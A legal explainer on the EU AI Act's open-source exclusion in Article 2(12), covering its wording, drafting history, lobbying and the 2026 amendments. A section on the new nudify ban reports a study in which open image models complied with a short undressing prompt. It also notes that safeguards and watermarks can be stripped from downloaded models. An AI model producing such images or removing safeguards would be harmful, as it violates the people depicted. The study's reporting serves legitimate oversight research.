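# The EU AI Act's exclusion for free and open-source AI systems: Article 2(12)

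## What does Article 2(12) say, and how does the Act around it work?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages. The Act binds those who supply AI systems in the EU, including suppliers based in other countries, and those who use them there in their work. Article 2 sets this scope and lists exclusions, such as purely military uses and systems built solely for scientific research. Under Article 2(12), the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", which let anyone use, study, change and share the software. The Act still applies if someone places such a system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk AI system, or as one that falls under the prohibitions of Article 5 or the transparency duties of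 Article 50.

The wording dates from June 2024, when the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the Act. Two years later they amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026 that postpones some of the Act's duties and simplifies others. They did not change the open-source exclusion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaces paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act in which the law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in colour, shows no changes to paragraph 12.

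### Tiers and roles

Duties under the Act depend on risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. High-risk systems, the second level, are lawful, but their providers must meet heavy requirements on matters such as risk management, data and documentation. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam scoring or credit scoring. The third level covers systems such as chatbots and image generators, for which Article 50 requires disclosure that AI is involved. All other systems, such as spam filters and the AI in video games, carry almost no duties. The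 levels can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, and Article 50's disclosure requirement also applies because it talks to people.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then, using their own name, places it on the market or puts it into service, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A software firm that sells a CV-sorting program is its provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

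Article 2(12) mentions neither role. It excludes the system itself from the Act, so when the exclusion applies, it frees both the developer and any business that uses the software from the Act's obligations for that system. Whether it applies depends on four questions: whether the software is an AI system, whether its developer released it under the right kind of licence, whether anyone has placed it on the market or put it into service, and, if so, as what kind of system.

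### An AI system under an open licence

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to Recital 97 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. Recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, guide its interpretation but impose no duties. Someone who uploads only the trained parameters of a birdsong recogniser has released a model. Adding an app that lets users submit a recording and read the answer makes it an AI system.

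The distinction matters because much open-source AI consists of bare models. According to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the Act covers only AI systems and general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. A narrow model like the birdsong recogniser, released openly and on its own, therefore falls outside the Act and does not need the exclusion. A large language model released as a bare file of parameters cannot use the exclusion, because the file is not a system. It comes under a different chapter of the Act, which has a separate and only partial exemption for open releases.

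Article 3 does not define a free and open-source licence. The nearest thing to a definition is in recital 102, reprinted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*. It describes a licence that lets people share the software openly and lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute it, with or without changes. The licence may require users to credit the original provider and to pass the work on under the same or comparable terms. Lawyers dispute which well-known AI licences meet this description and what happens when a developer charges money.

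The same recital favours such releases because openly licensed software, data and models can contribute to research and innovation and can bring the EU economy significant opportunities for growth. Recital 102 also connects openness with transparency, but only for general-purpose models whose makers publish the parameters, the architecture and information on usage. It contains no finding that open systems are less dangerous than closed ones, which may help to explain why the exclusion does not cover systems in the Act's risk tiers.

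### Placing on the market and putting into service

All three exceptions depend on two terms from EU product law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page has the definitions, in points 9 to 11:

- "Placing on the market" (point 9) is "the first making available" of an AI system, or of a general-purpose AI model, on the Union market.
- "Making available on the market" (point 10) is supplying a system or model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free.
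- "Putting into service" (point 11) is supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use", within the Union and for the purpose that its provider intends.

Point 9 depends on point 10, so nobody can place a system on the market without a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial. A company that gives away an open-source assistant to attract customers for its paid hosting is supplying it in the course of business, and so places it on the market. A student who uploads a weekend project to a public code repository, with no business behind it, probably does not. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a practical guide written mainly for developers of general-purpose models, likewise treats development outside commercial activity as beyond the Act's scope. However, the Act does not define "commercial activity", which leaves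 the status of many projects unclear, such as those funded by donations, grants or the paid time of a company's engineers. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page offers a little help by saying that making components available through open repositories should not in itself count as monetisation. That passage is about charging money, which is a different test, but it would be odd to treat an upload as commercial merely because of where it happened.

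Point 11 contains no commercial condition. Suppose the student's project ranks job applications, a purpose listed in Annex III. If she gives the program to a local employer who starts using it to choose staff, she has supplied it for first use directly to a deployer, so she has put it into service as a high-risk system. The exclusion then no longer applies, even though she was not paid and runs no business.

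The case is harder if the employer finds the program in the repository and installs it without contacting her. Uploading a program to a public repository is not obviously a supply "directly to the deployer". The words "for own use" might cover the employer's installation, but they more naturally describe a developer who builds a system and then runs it, because the Act defines a provider as someone who developed the system or had it developed. If neither phrase applies, nobody has placed the program on the market or put it into service, so the exclusion still covers it and the employer could screen applicants with it outside the Act. The literal text leaves this possibility open, but a court would have good reason to avoid it, since Article 1 lists a high level of protection for fundamental rights among the Act's purposes. The court could do so by reading "own use" to include the employer's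 installation.

Article 5's prohibitions typically cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it, but the exception in Article 2(12) mentions only the first two. Someone who uses an open-source system for a banned purpose could therefore argue that the ban does not apply to them if no one has supplied the system commercially or put it into service. The argument is not strong, because starting to use a system for that purpose will often count as putting it into service for one's own use, and because accepting it would defeat the point of a ban on use.

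### High-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50

Supplying an open-source AI system does not by itself end the exclusion. The exception applies only if someone supplies the system *as* one of the three listed kinds. For example, a company may place an open-source spam filter on the EU market commercially, and the Act still does not apply.

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends largely on what its developer says it is for. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A text classifier documented as a way to sort customer emails is not a hiring tool, but the same code would normally become high-risk if the developer added a page recommending it for ranking CVs. Article 50 depends less on the developer's description and mostly on what the system does, such as conversing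 with people or generating images.

Article 2(12) also doesn't specify who must place the system on the market. If a second company takes the email classifier and sells it for recruitment, it places a high-risk system on the market, and its product loses the exclusion. The original developer's version should keep it. Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, supports this reading. When someone else turns a system into a high-risk one, the initial provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. If the initial provider has clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to hand over documentation either.

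If an open-source system falls under one of the exceptions, the whole Act applies to it. Article 2(12) has the form "this law does not apply, unless", and nothing in it suggests that only the article that triggered the exception then applies. An open-source chatbot that falls under Article 50 is therefore fully covered by the Act, although most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems and will not affect it.

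In *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, Cailean Osborne (2025) concludes that the exclusion covers only systems of minimal or no risk. This is right for anything a business releases, but slightly too narrow for the student's upload, which may stay outside the Act despite its high-risk purpose as long as nobody puts it into service.

### Dates of application

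Article 2 has applied since 2 February 2025, and so has the exclusion. The rules behind its three exceptions start at different times, which the Digital Omnibus changed in part. Osborne's guide, like others from before July 2026, still has the old dates for high-risk systems. The legislators postponed these duties because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The current dates, from the Official Journal of the European Union, are these:

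| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original prohibitions in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| The new prohibition on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

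Providers whose content generators were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), on marking synthetic content. A high-risk system already on the market or in service when the high-risk duties start is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Open-source projects that publish new versions every few weeks may soon lose this protection.

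In December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply to an open-source hiring tool, whether or not the exclusion covers it, but Article 50 duties already apply to an open-source chatbot.

### Who decides what the words mean

The European Commission issues guidelines on how to apply the Act. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, dated 20 July 2026, the Commission approved guidelines on Article 50 but put off their formal adoption until all the language versions were ready. Such guidelines are not binding. According to LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*, the Commission acknowledged in its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Only that court can settle what "commercial activity" or "own use" means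 in Article 2(12).

In practice the guidelines will have influence long before a case reaches court. The law firm William Fry, in *Part 1*, its commentary on the draft Article 50 guidelines, expects national authorities to follow them closely and to have to justify any departure. Article 99(1) of the Act also requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they implement their rules on penalties. A developer who relies on a more generous reading of the exclusion than the Commission's may be right, but might have to go to court to prove it.

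## How did the exclusion get into the Act, and who lobbied for it?

The exclusion came from the European Parliament. The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopt a position and negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. When the trilogues on the AI Act began in mid-2023, only the Parliament's text exempted open-source work.

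### The drafts up to June 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no open-source exclusion, and open-source developers saw little need for one. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by six organisations from July 2023, describes the proposal as covering only high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service. On this reading, models and other components were not covered until someone built them into such a system. This reading omits the proposal's bans and transparency duties, but those also applied to systems rather than components.

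The Council's position of December 2022 worried them more. It extended modified versions of many high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems", even if the developer had released only a pre-trained model. The definition of these systems expressly included open-source software. According to Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*, a provider could escape these requirements by, for example, excluding high-risk uses or being a small or medium-sized enterprise, but not by using an open licence. A commentary from the think tank Brookings (2022) had already called the plan harmful, arguing that legal liability would undermine the development of open models.

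Meanwhile, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had drafted an exclusion. *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper from the code-sharing platform GitHub, reproduces the committee's text of September 2022. Article 2(4a) of that text would have excluded "Open Source AI systems" from the Act until someone put them into service or supplied them for payment. Charging for technical support, or for access to the system as a service, would also have ended the exclusion. Whoever put the system into service would have taken over the provider's obligations.

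This was only an opinion for the two lead committees, which adopted a different version on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament followed on 14 June. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file, the vote on the whole package was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, and members added the open-source exemption to boost innovation and support smaller firms.

The European Parliament's amendments, in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), added an Article 2(5e) that exempted "AI components provided under free and open-source licences" from the Act, except to the extent that a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. The article's last sentence excluded foundation models from the exemption. The Parliament defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output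 and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The exclusion first appeared in the Parliament's position of June 2023, which lists Article 2(5e) as Amendment 164 and marks it "new". *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026), a legal study, gives that date in one passage but dates the exclusion to the deal of December 2023 in another. The idea is older, as the Legal Affairs Committee's draft shows.

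### From components to systems

On 7 December 2023, during the last round of talks, Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) described a leaked compromise that exempted open-source releases unless they were, for example, high-risk or used for banned purposes. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement two days later. According to Kazeeva, it contained the exclusion as Article 2(5g), in almost the same words as the final Article 2(12). The exclusion now covered "AI systems" instead of the earlier text's "AI components", and it no longer included the sentence on foundation models.

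The first change made the exclusion plainly cover finished software, such as a complete open-source spam filter. Under the Parliament's version, the filter's developer would have had to argue that a whole program was a "component", which the draft did not define. The final exclusion no longer mentions components, but most of them are outside the Act anyway. Article 25(4) separately exempts the makers of most open-source components from the duty to help companies that build them into high-risk systems.

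Providers of open foundation models still had duties after the second change, although it appears to favour them. The negotiators renamed these models general-purpose AI models and set out their providers' duties in a separate chapter. Article 2(12) now covered only systems, so it no longer needed a sentence to exclude the models. The change helps developers who build on such models. An open-source program that uses a large language model to sort invoices can fall under the exclusion, even though the model's provider still has duties.

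A smaller change made the text less clear. In the Parliament's version, a component lost its exemption only "to the extent" that a provider supplied it as part of a regulated system, so a library inside someone's hiring tool would have remained exempt everywhere else. The final text uses "unless" instead, and readers have to infer that a developer's own version keeps the exclusion when another company sells a high-risk version.

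Open-source developers also lost a protection in the recitals. The Parliament's recital 12b stated that neither collaborative development nor an upload to an open repository should count as placing a component on the market or putting it into service. The final recital 103 says only that such an upload should not in itself count as monetisation. The Parliament's wording would have largely settled the status of a student's weekend project under the Act. The negotiators may have rejected the idea, or they may merely have rewritten the passage to focus on price.

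### What the open-source organisations asked for

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, made five recommendations in its paper of October 2022:

1. The recitals should state that code and pre-trained models that cannot produce outputs directly are not AI systems.
2. The recitals should also make clear that platforms like GitHub are not "distributors" of AI systems.
3. The research exemption should cover the sharing of open-source code and models.
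4. The Council should delete the sentence that brought pre-trained general-purpose models into the Act.
5. The Act should recognise the special role of open-source software, as the draft Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, already did.

GitHub got part of what it asked for. Recital 97 of the final Act treats models as components rather than systems, and the final text dropped the Council's whole approach to general-purpose systems, including the sentence at issue. However, the definition of a distributor has no exception for code-sharing platforms, and the research exclusion does not mention sharing code.

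GitHub also proposed edits to the Legal Affairs Committee's exclusion, one of which narrowed it. Under the committee's version, the Act would have applied to open-source systems once someone put them into service or charged for them. GitHub wanted the Act to apply as well to any open-source system supplied as a high-risk system, even for free, so that nobody could use an open licence to avoid the rules. It took this from wording that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had considered. Every later version of the exclusion has a high-risk exception.

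GitHub continued lobbying. According to its *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company recommended a tailored exemption to the Parliament, and its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, made the case to policymakers in Brussels. After the June vote, GitHub's Shelley McKinley (2023) welcomed the Parliament's provisions and urged the negotiators to keep them. She argued that whoever builds open components into an application should be responsible for compliance.

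The July 2023 paper came from Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future, a mix of companies and non-profit groups. They too made five recommendations, with mixed results:

| Recommendation | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | Article 3 has no definition; recital 103 gives a description |
| Make clear that open collaboration and uploads to public repositories do not subject developers to the Act | Only the weaker recital on monetisation, and the relief in Article 25(4) |
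| Support an AI Office that works with the open-source community | An AI Office inside the Commission, not the independent body that the Parliament wanted |
| Let the research exemption cover limited testing in real-world conditions | The research exclusion still leaves out such testing |
| Set proportionate requirements for foundation models | Basic duties for general-purpose models, and further duties for those with systemic risk |

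The fourth request was mainly about public demonstrations. Developers often put a model online so that others can look for faults in it, and the coalition feared that the Parliament's text would treat this as testing that the exemption didn't cover.

The fifth mattered most to the groups that trained models. The Parliament wanted providers of foundation models to run a quality management system, involve independent experts, record energy use and keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI and its co-signatories replied that volunteer projects have no compliance staff and usually do not control the computers they train on. EleutherAI had been an informal group of researchers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have kept its records. The coalition accepted duties on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for all foundation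 models put into service or made available on the market. It wanted the heavier duties to apply only to models in commercial use or above some threshold.

Other critics thought the Parliament's exception covered little. In *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Open Future doubted that it covered more than components that do nothing on their own, because so many useful systems contain a foundation model or interact with people. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI pointed to a contradiction between the recitals, which implied that a model in a public repository was not on the market, and the binding articles, which excluded models from the exemption. The company, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, wanted the articles changed to match the recitals.

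### Meta's amendments

In September 2023, Meta went further than the coalition and sent member states a 134-page document that set the three institutions' texts beside its own preferred wording. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, says only an organisation with substantial resources could provide that level of detail.

Kazeeva reports that Meta's first proposed amendment deleted the sentence denying the exemption to foundation models. Meta argued that the sentence would discourage companies from releasing such models openly and was inconsistent with the Act's risk-based approach. It thought foundation models should have duties only when they met the high-risk threshold. Another proposed amendment extended the exemption beyond free and open-source licences to "similarly permissive licences" that give open access to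 a model and let others use, copy and modify it, whether or not a commercial company provides it.

Meta had an interest in this addition because it releases its Llama models under its own licence. In a 2025 letter to the Commission, available from the Open Source Initiative (2025), members of the Parliament complained that this licence forbids the use of Llama to train other AI systems and forces highly successful developers to negotiate special terms with Meta. Meta's wording, which the negotiators did not adopt, would have allowed the company to argue that a licence with such limits was permissive enough.

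The sentence on foundation models did disappear, and Kazeeva sees Meta's approach in the Act because it exempts open general-purpose models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. The resemblance is loose, since Meta wanted open foundation models to have no obligations below the high-risk threshold, while the Act imposes at least some duties on the provider of every general-purpose model it covers. The outcome is closer to the two levels the coalition had proposed in July.

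### The safety case against an exemption

Other researchers argued in 2023 that openness is a poor reason for lighter rules because it can make the most capable models more dangerous. Kazeeva summarises a paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They argued that publishing the code of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, but expected the balance to tip towards attackers with increasingly capable foundation models. They wanted governments to oversee open releases and to back this up with licensing requirements, liability law and fines.

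The comparison with software might fail for two reasons. A programmer can fix a flaw in a program by publishing an update that most users will install, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once other people have copied them. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. On this view, an exemption for open release rewards developers for giving up control of their models.

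The coalition answered that openness also exposes harm. It cited Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into flattering portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa relied on Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public, so a reporter could trace the problem to specific images in that data. The coalition argued that closed systems have similar biases but that outsiders cannot find the cause. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Kazeeva also cites, wrote that security experts had long argued over whether to publish hacking tools that defenders also use, and that most had concluded that publication did more good than harm, partly because attackers would often get the tools anyway.

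Neither reply fully meets the objection. The Lensa case shows that outsiders can diagnose a fault in an open model, but the faulty copies remain in circulation afterwards. The agency's comparison holds only if attackers could obtain an equally capable model elsewhere, which is least likely for the most advanced models. But the objection has little bearing on Article 2(12) as adopted, because it concerns the dangers of highly capable foundation models, which a stand-alone spam filter doesn't share. The Parliament's draft had excluded foundation models from the exemption, and the final Act regulates them in a separate chapter.

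### Did Big Tech write the exclusion?

Corporate Europe Observatory found that 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October, were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had 97 meetings, of which 84 were with these groups, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The investigation also quotes papers in which Google and Microsoft opposed requirements to disclose copyrighted training data.

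Industry had far better access than anyone else, but the figures cover every meeting on AI, and the investigation does not discuss the open-source provisions, so we can't tell what industry said about open source. Kazeeva uses these figures to support an inference about Article 54(6), which frees many open-model providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. She writes that this advantage "appears to be the result" of lobbying by Big Tech, most of which is American. That is plausible, but it concerns the model exemption and doesn't explain Article 2(12).

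Meta's September 2023 document cannot be the origin of Article 2(12), because the Parliament had adopted its version three months earlier. The best evidence of corporate influence concerns GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that asked for an exemption, proposed wording for it and lobbied the Parliament directly. The Legal Affairs Committee's draft is a month older than GitHub's paper, but that does not prove that the committee acted independently, because GitHub says it had taken part in the debate since 2021. But non-profit groups such as Creative Commons wanted much the same protection for developers who merely share their code (*European Parliament gives green light to AI Act*, 2023), and the high-risk exception that GitHub supported made the exclusion less useful to companies.

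National industrial policy may have mattered more in the final weeks. France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of generative models to regulate themselves, which Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo describe as an apparent effort to support local startups. They name France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha as European companies working in open source, and both had criticised the EU's plans. Such pressure could help explain why the foundation-model sentence disappeared, but so could the fact that models now had their own chapter.

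## What does the exclusion free anyone from?

The Act imposes no duties on an open-source AI system that falls outside the three exceptions. However, the exceptions cover nearly all the duties the Act attaches to AI systems. The value of the exclusion therefore depends on how many systems fall outside the exceptions and what the Act would otherwise have required of those systems.

### High-risk systems

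Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III usually depends on the purpose its developer states, so a program that turns scanned documents into text does not become high-risk just because one employer runs CVs through it.

Under Article 6(3), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception. A tool that converts CVs to a common layout might qualify, unlike one that scores applicants.

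For regulated products, the 2026 amendments make high-risk classification depend more on a component's intended purpose. A component now has a safety function only if that purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a lift run more efficiently is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, suggest that researchers could declare science as the intended purpose of a system they publish. They think this would fail if the system posed obvious risks to fundamental rights, health or safety.

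### The two prohibitions added in 2026

Most of Article 5 concerns practices that few open-source projects pursue, such as social scoring. The Digital Omnibus added two prohibitions that matter more to open-source projects. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, both apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces them to the Council's March 2026 negotiating position and a parallel move in the Parliament.

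Many general image generators can produce such material, so a ban based on capability alone would have covered much lawful open-source software. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, warned in April that a ban could be too broad in this way. The group wanted the ban to apply only where a system lacked adequate safeguards and nobody corrected misuse.

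The final text has a similar limit. Article 5(1a) prohibits supplying a system in two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the banned material.
- The system's design or capabilities make that outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

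Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output, and also mentions open-source releases. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. A company that runs its generator on its own website can block an abusive user, but once people have downloaded a program, its developer can do little more than publish a safer version.

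### Article 50 and the Commission's guidelines

Article 50 probably takes more open-source systems out of the exclusion than the other two exceptions, because it covers chatbots and content generators of all kinds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), whose content the Commission approved on 20 July, set out four duties:

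| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI output |
| Article 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them |
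| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deep fakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest |

Each duty has exceptions. For example, providers do not have to tell people they are talking to a chatbot when that is obvious, and publishers do not have to label a text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for.

The first of two paragraphs on open source in section 2.4.3 of the guidelines concludes that providers and deployers of open-source systems within Article 50 must meet its transparency duties. It paraphrases Article 2(12) but omits the condition that someone has placed the system on the market or put it into service. Readers might conclude that a student owes these duties as soon as they upload a chatbot. The Act's wording should prevail, and under Article 3 a person who has neither placed a system on the market nor put one into service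 is not a provider.

According to the second paragraph, Article 50 does not bind suppliers of open-source components, such as data, tools or models, that are not themselves AI systems. The Commission still encourages these suppliers to build in transparency measures where proportionate and feasible.

Examples elsewhere in the guidelines leave much ordinary software outside Article 50. Spam filters, recommender systems, translation and transcription tools, and predictive maintenance in factories do not interact with people in the relevant sense. Providers must mark summaries and paraphrases, but not source code, corrected grammar or translated text. The Commission reads Article 50(2) as applying only if no exception does. This suggests that an open-source translation program does not "fall under" Article 50 at all, and so keeps the exclusion.

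### What is left to lift

The main duty that remains for such a program is AI literacy. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the 2026 wording, they must "take measures to support the development" of it but need not guarantee any specific level. The duty applies to AI systems at every level of risk, so without the exclusion it would cover a company that runs an open-source spam filter. The exclusion makes little difference here, because a company whose staff also use a commercial chatbot has to take such measures anyway.

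The exclusion's other effects are inferences from the words "does not apply", since neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines spell them out.

The exclusion may free some providers from documentation and registration duties. A provider who decides under Article 6(3) that an Annex III system is not high-risk must document that assessment under Article 6(4) and register the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). If the system is open-source and the assessment is correct, nobody has supplied it "as" a high-risk system, so on a literal reading neither duty applies. A court might resist that reading, because authorities use the register to find providers who have classified their own systems as not high-risk. Recital 22 of the European Union's 2026 regulation calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. If the assessment is wrong, the provider has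 no protection, because the exclusion never covered a system supplied for a high-risk purpose. Keeping a written assessment would therefore be prudent even if the law doesn't require one.

The Act's market-surveillance powers should not apply to excluded systems either. Authorities could not use them to fine the developer of an excluded spam filter or order the filter's withdrawal. They must still be able to check whether the exclusion applies, so they can presumably ask for the information they need to do so. Data protection, consumer protection and product safety laws still apply.

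The exclusion may even deprive a developer of a legal permission. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. This permission extends beyond high-risk systems. If the Act does not apply to an open-source system, its developer presumably cannot rely on Article 4a and would need another legal basis in data protection law.

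### A CV-screening tool in three hands

Suppose a hobbyist writes a program that scores CVs against a job description and posts it under an open licence. Annex III lists this use as high-risk, and the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the program profiles applicants. She is its provider only if she has placed it on the market or put it into service. According to Wernick and Meding, occasional supplies by hobbyists are not commercial under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. On that basis, posting the program does not place it on the market or make her its provider.

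Wernick and Meding themselves prefer a wider reading, in which "commercial activity" includes professional activity. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and that many high-risk uses are by public bodies, which a narrow reading could exempt. Under their reading, the Act is more likely to cover a university researcher than a hobbyist.

Next, a software company adapts the program and posts its own version to attract customers. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system, although the download is free. Despite the open licence, from December 2027 it will have to run a risk management system, meet data-quality requirements, keep technical documentation, declare conformity and register the tool.

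An employer who downloads the company's version and uses it to choose staff is a deployer, and the company remains the provider. The employer has its own duties. For example, it will have to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

If the employer takes the hobbyist's version instead, there may be no provider, and whether the Act applies at all depends on the unsettled meaning of "own use".

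If the employer retrains the program on its past hiring decisions and runs the result under its own name, it would become the provider of the retrained tool, by the reasoning in a European Commission example. In that example, a company that modifies a generative system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system.

### An open-source image generator

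A developer who releases only the parameters of an image model has no duty under Article 50(2), because the duty applies to AI systems and a model alone is not a system. A company that adds an interface and offers the result to the public as an app is the provider of a generative AI system and has to mark the images as AI-generated.

The Commission's guidelines divide that obligation in two. The app must add a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata, and the company must give people a way to detect it. The company may rely on a watermark that the model's developer has built in, but it remains responsible if the watermark is inadequate. The law requires only what is technically feasible and takes costs into account. However, the Commission regards feasibility as objective and independent of a provider's own resources, so a three-person project cannot use a lack of staff as an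 excuse. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

Open code makes marking harder, because anyone who downloads the app can delete the step that adds the watermark. The guidelines say marks should withstand adversarial attacks as far as feasible, but their section on open source does not discuss such deletion. A watermark trained into the model's parameters would be harder to remove, which is a reason for model developers to follow the Commission's advice. By the same reasoning as for the retrained hiring tool, a company that removes the watermark and offers the altered app under its own name would have to mark the output itself.

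The app must also comply with the new prohibitions. If the company advertises it for undressing people in photographs without their consent, the ban applies regardless of the app's safeguards. If the app is a general image editor, whether the ban applies depends on how easily it produces such images and what the company has done to prevent this.

*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a study by the European non-profit group AI Forensics, tested how easily open models do so. It examined Spaces, small web apps that developers use to run models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. The group gave the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces a picture of a person and the prompt "Same pose, same face, but topless", and seven complied. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderating their output.

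The researchers also set up a Space that logged requests but produced no images. It received more than a thousand requests in a week, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. Nearly three quarters were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone.

After these results, a supplier could hardly claim that the misuse was unforeseeable, and a six-word prompt is not a significant technical modification. The researchers used an AI-generated picture to minimise harm, so they did not create the banned material, but a real photograph would probably have worked just as well. A company that supplied one of the seven models in an app without safeguards would therefore probably break the ban, whatever the licence.

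It is less clear who the ban applies to on a platform like Hugging Face. The Next Web argues that bans on "nudify" apps miss the underlying models, which the next app can use just as easily. The wording of Article 5 partly supports this, because it covers AI systems but not models on their own. Defenders of open source reply that a repository does not build these tools or sell them for this purpose, and that by the same logic GitHub or any cloud provider would be at fault.

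The Act also leaves a gap for private users, because its duties on deployers do not bind people acting in a purely personal capacity. On a literal reading, a hobbyist's free Space with only private users might fall outside the ban altogether, because nobody has supplied it commercially or to a deployer. Criminal law may still punish the people who make the images. On 30 July, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission was examining the findings and had pointed to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

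### Only Article 50, or the whole Act?

Commentators describe an open-source chatbot's position under the Act differently. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *Deciphering the EU AI Act* that open-source systems under Article 50 "are not excluded from the scope of the Act". *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) also says the Act applies to them. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) instead lists only high-risk and prohibited systems as exceptions to the exclusion, but adds that the transparency obligations "still apply". On that reading, the chatbot is outside the Act except for Article 50.

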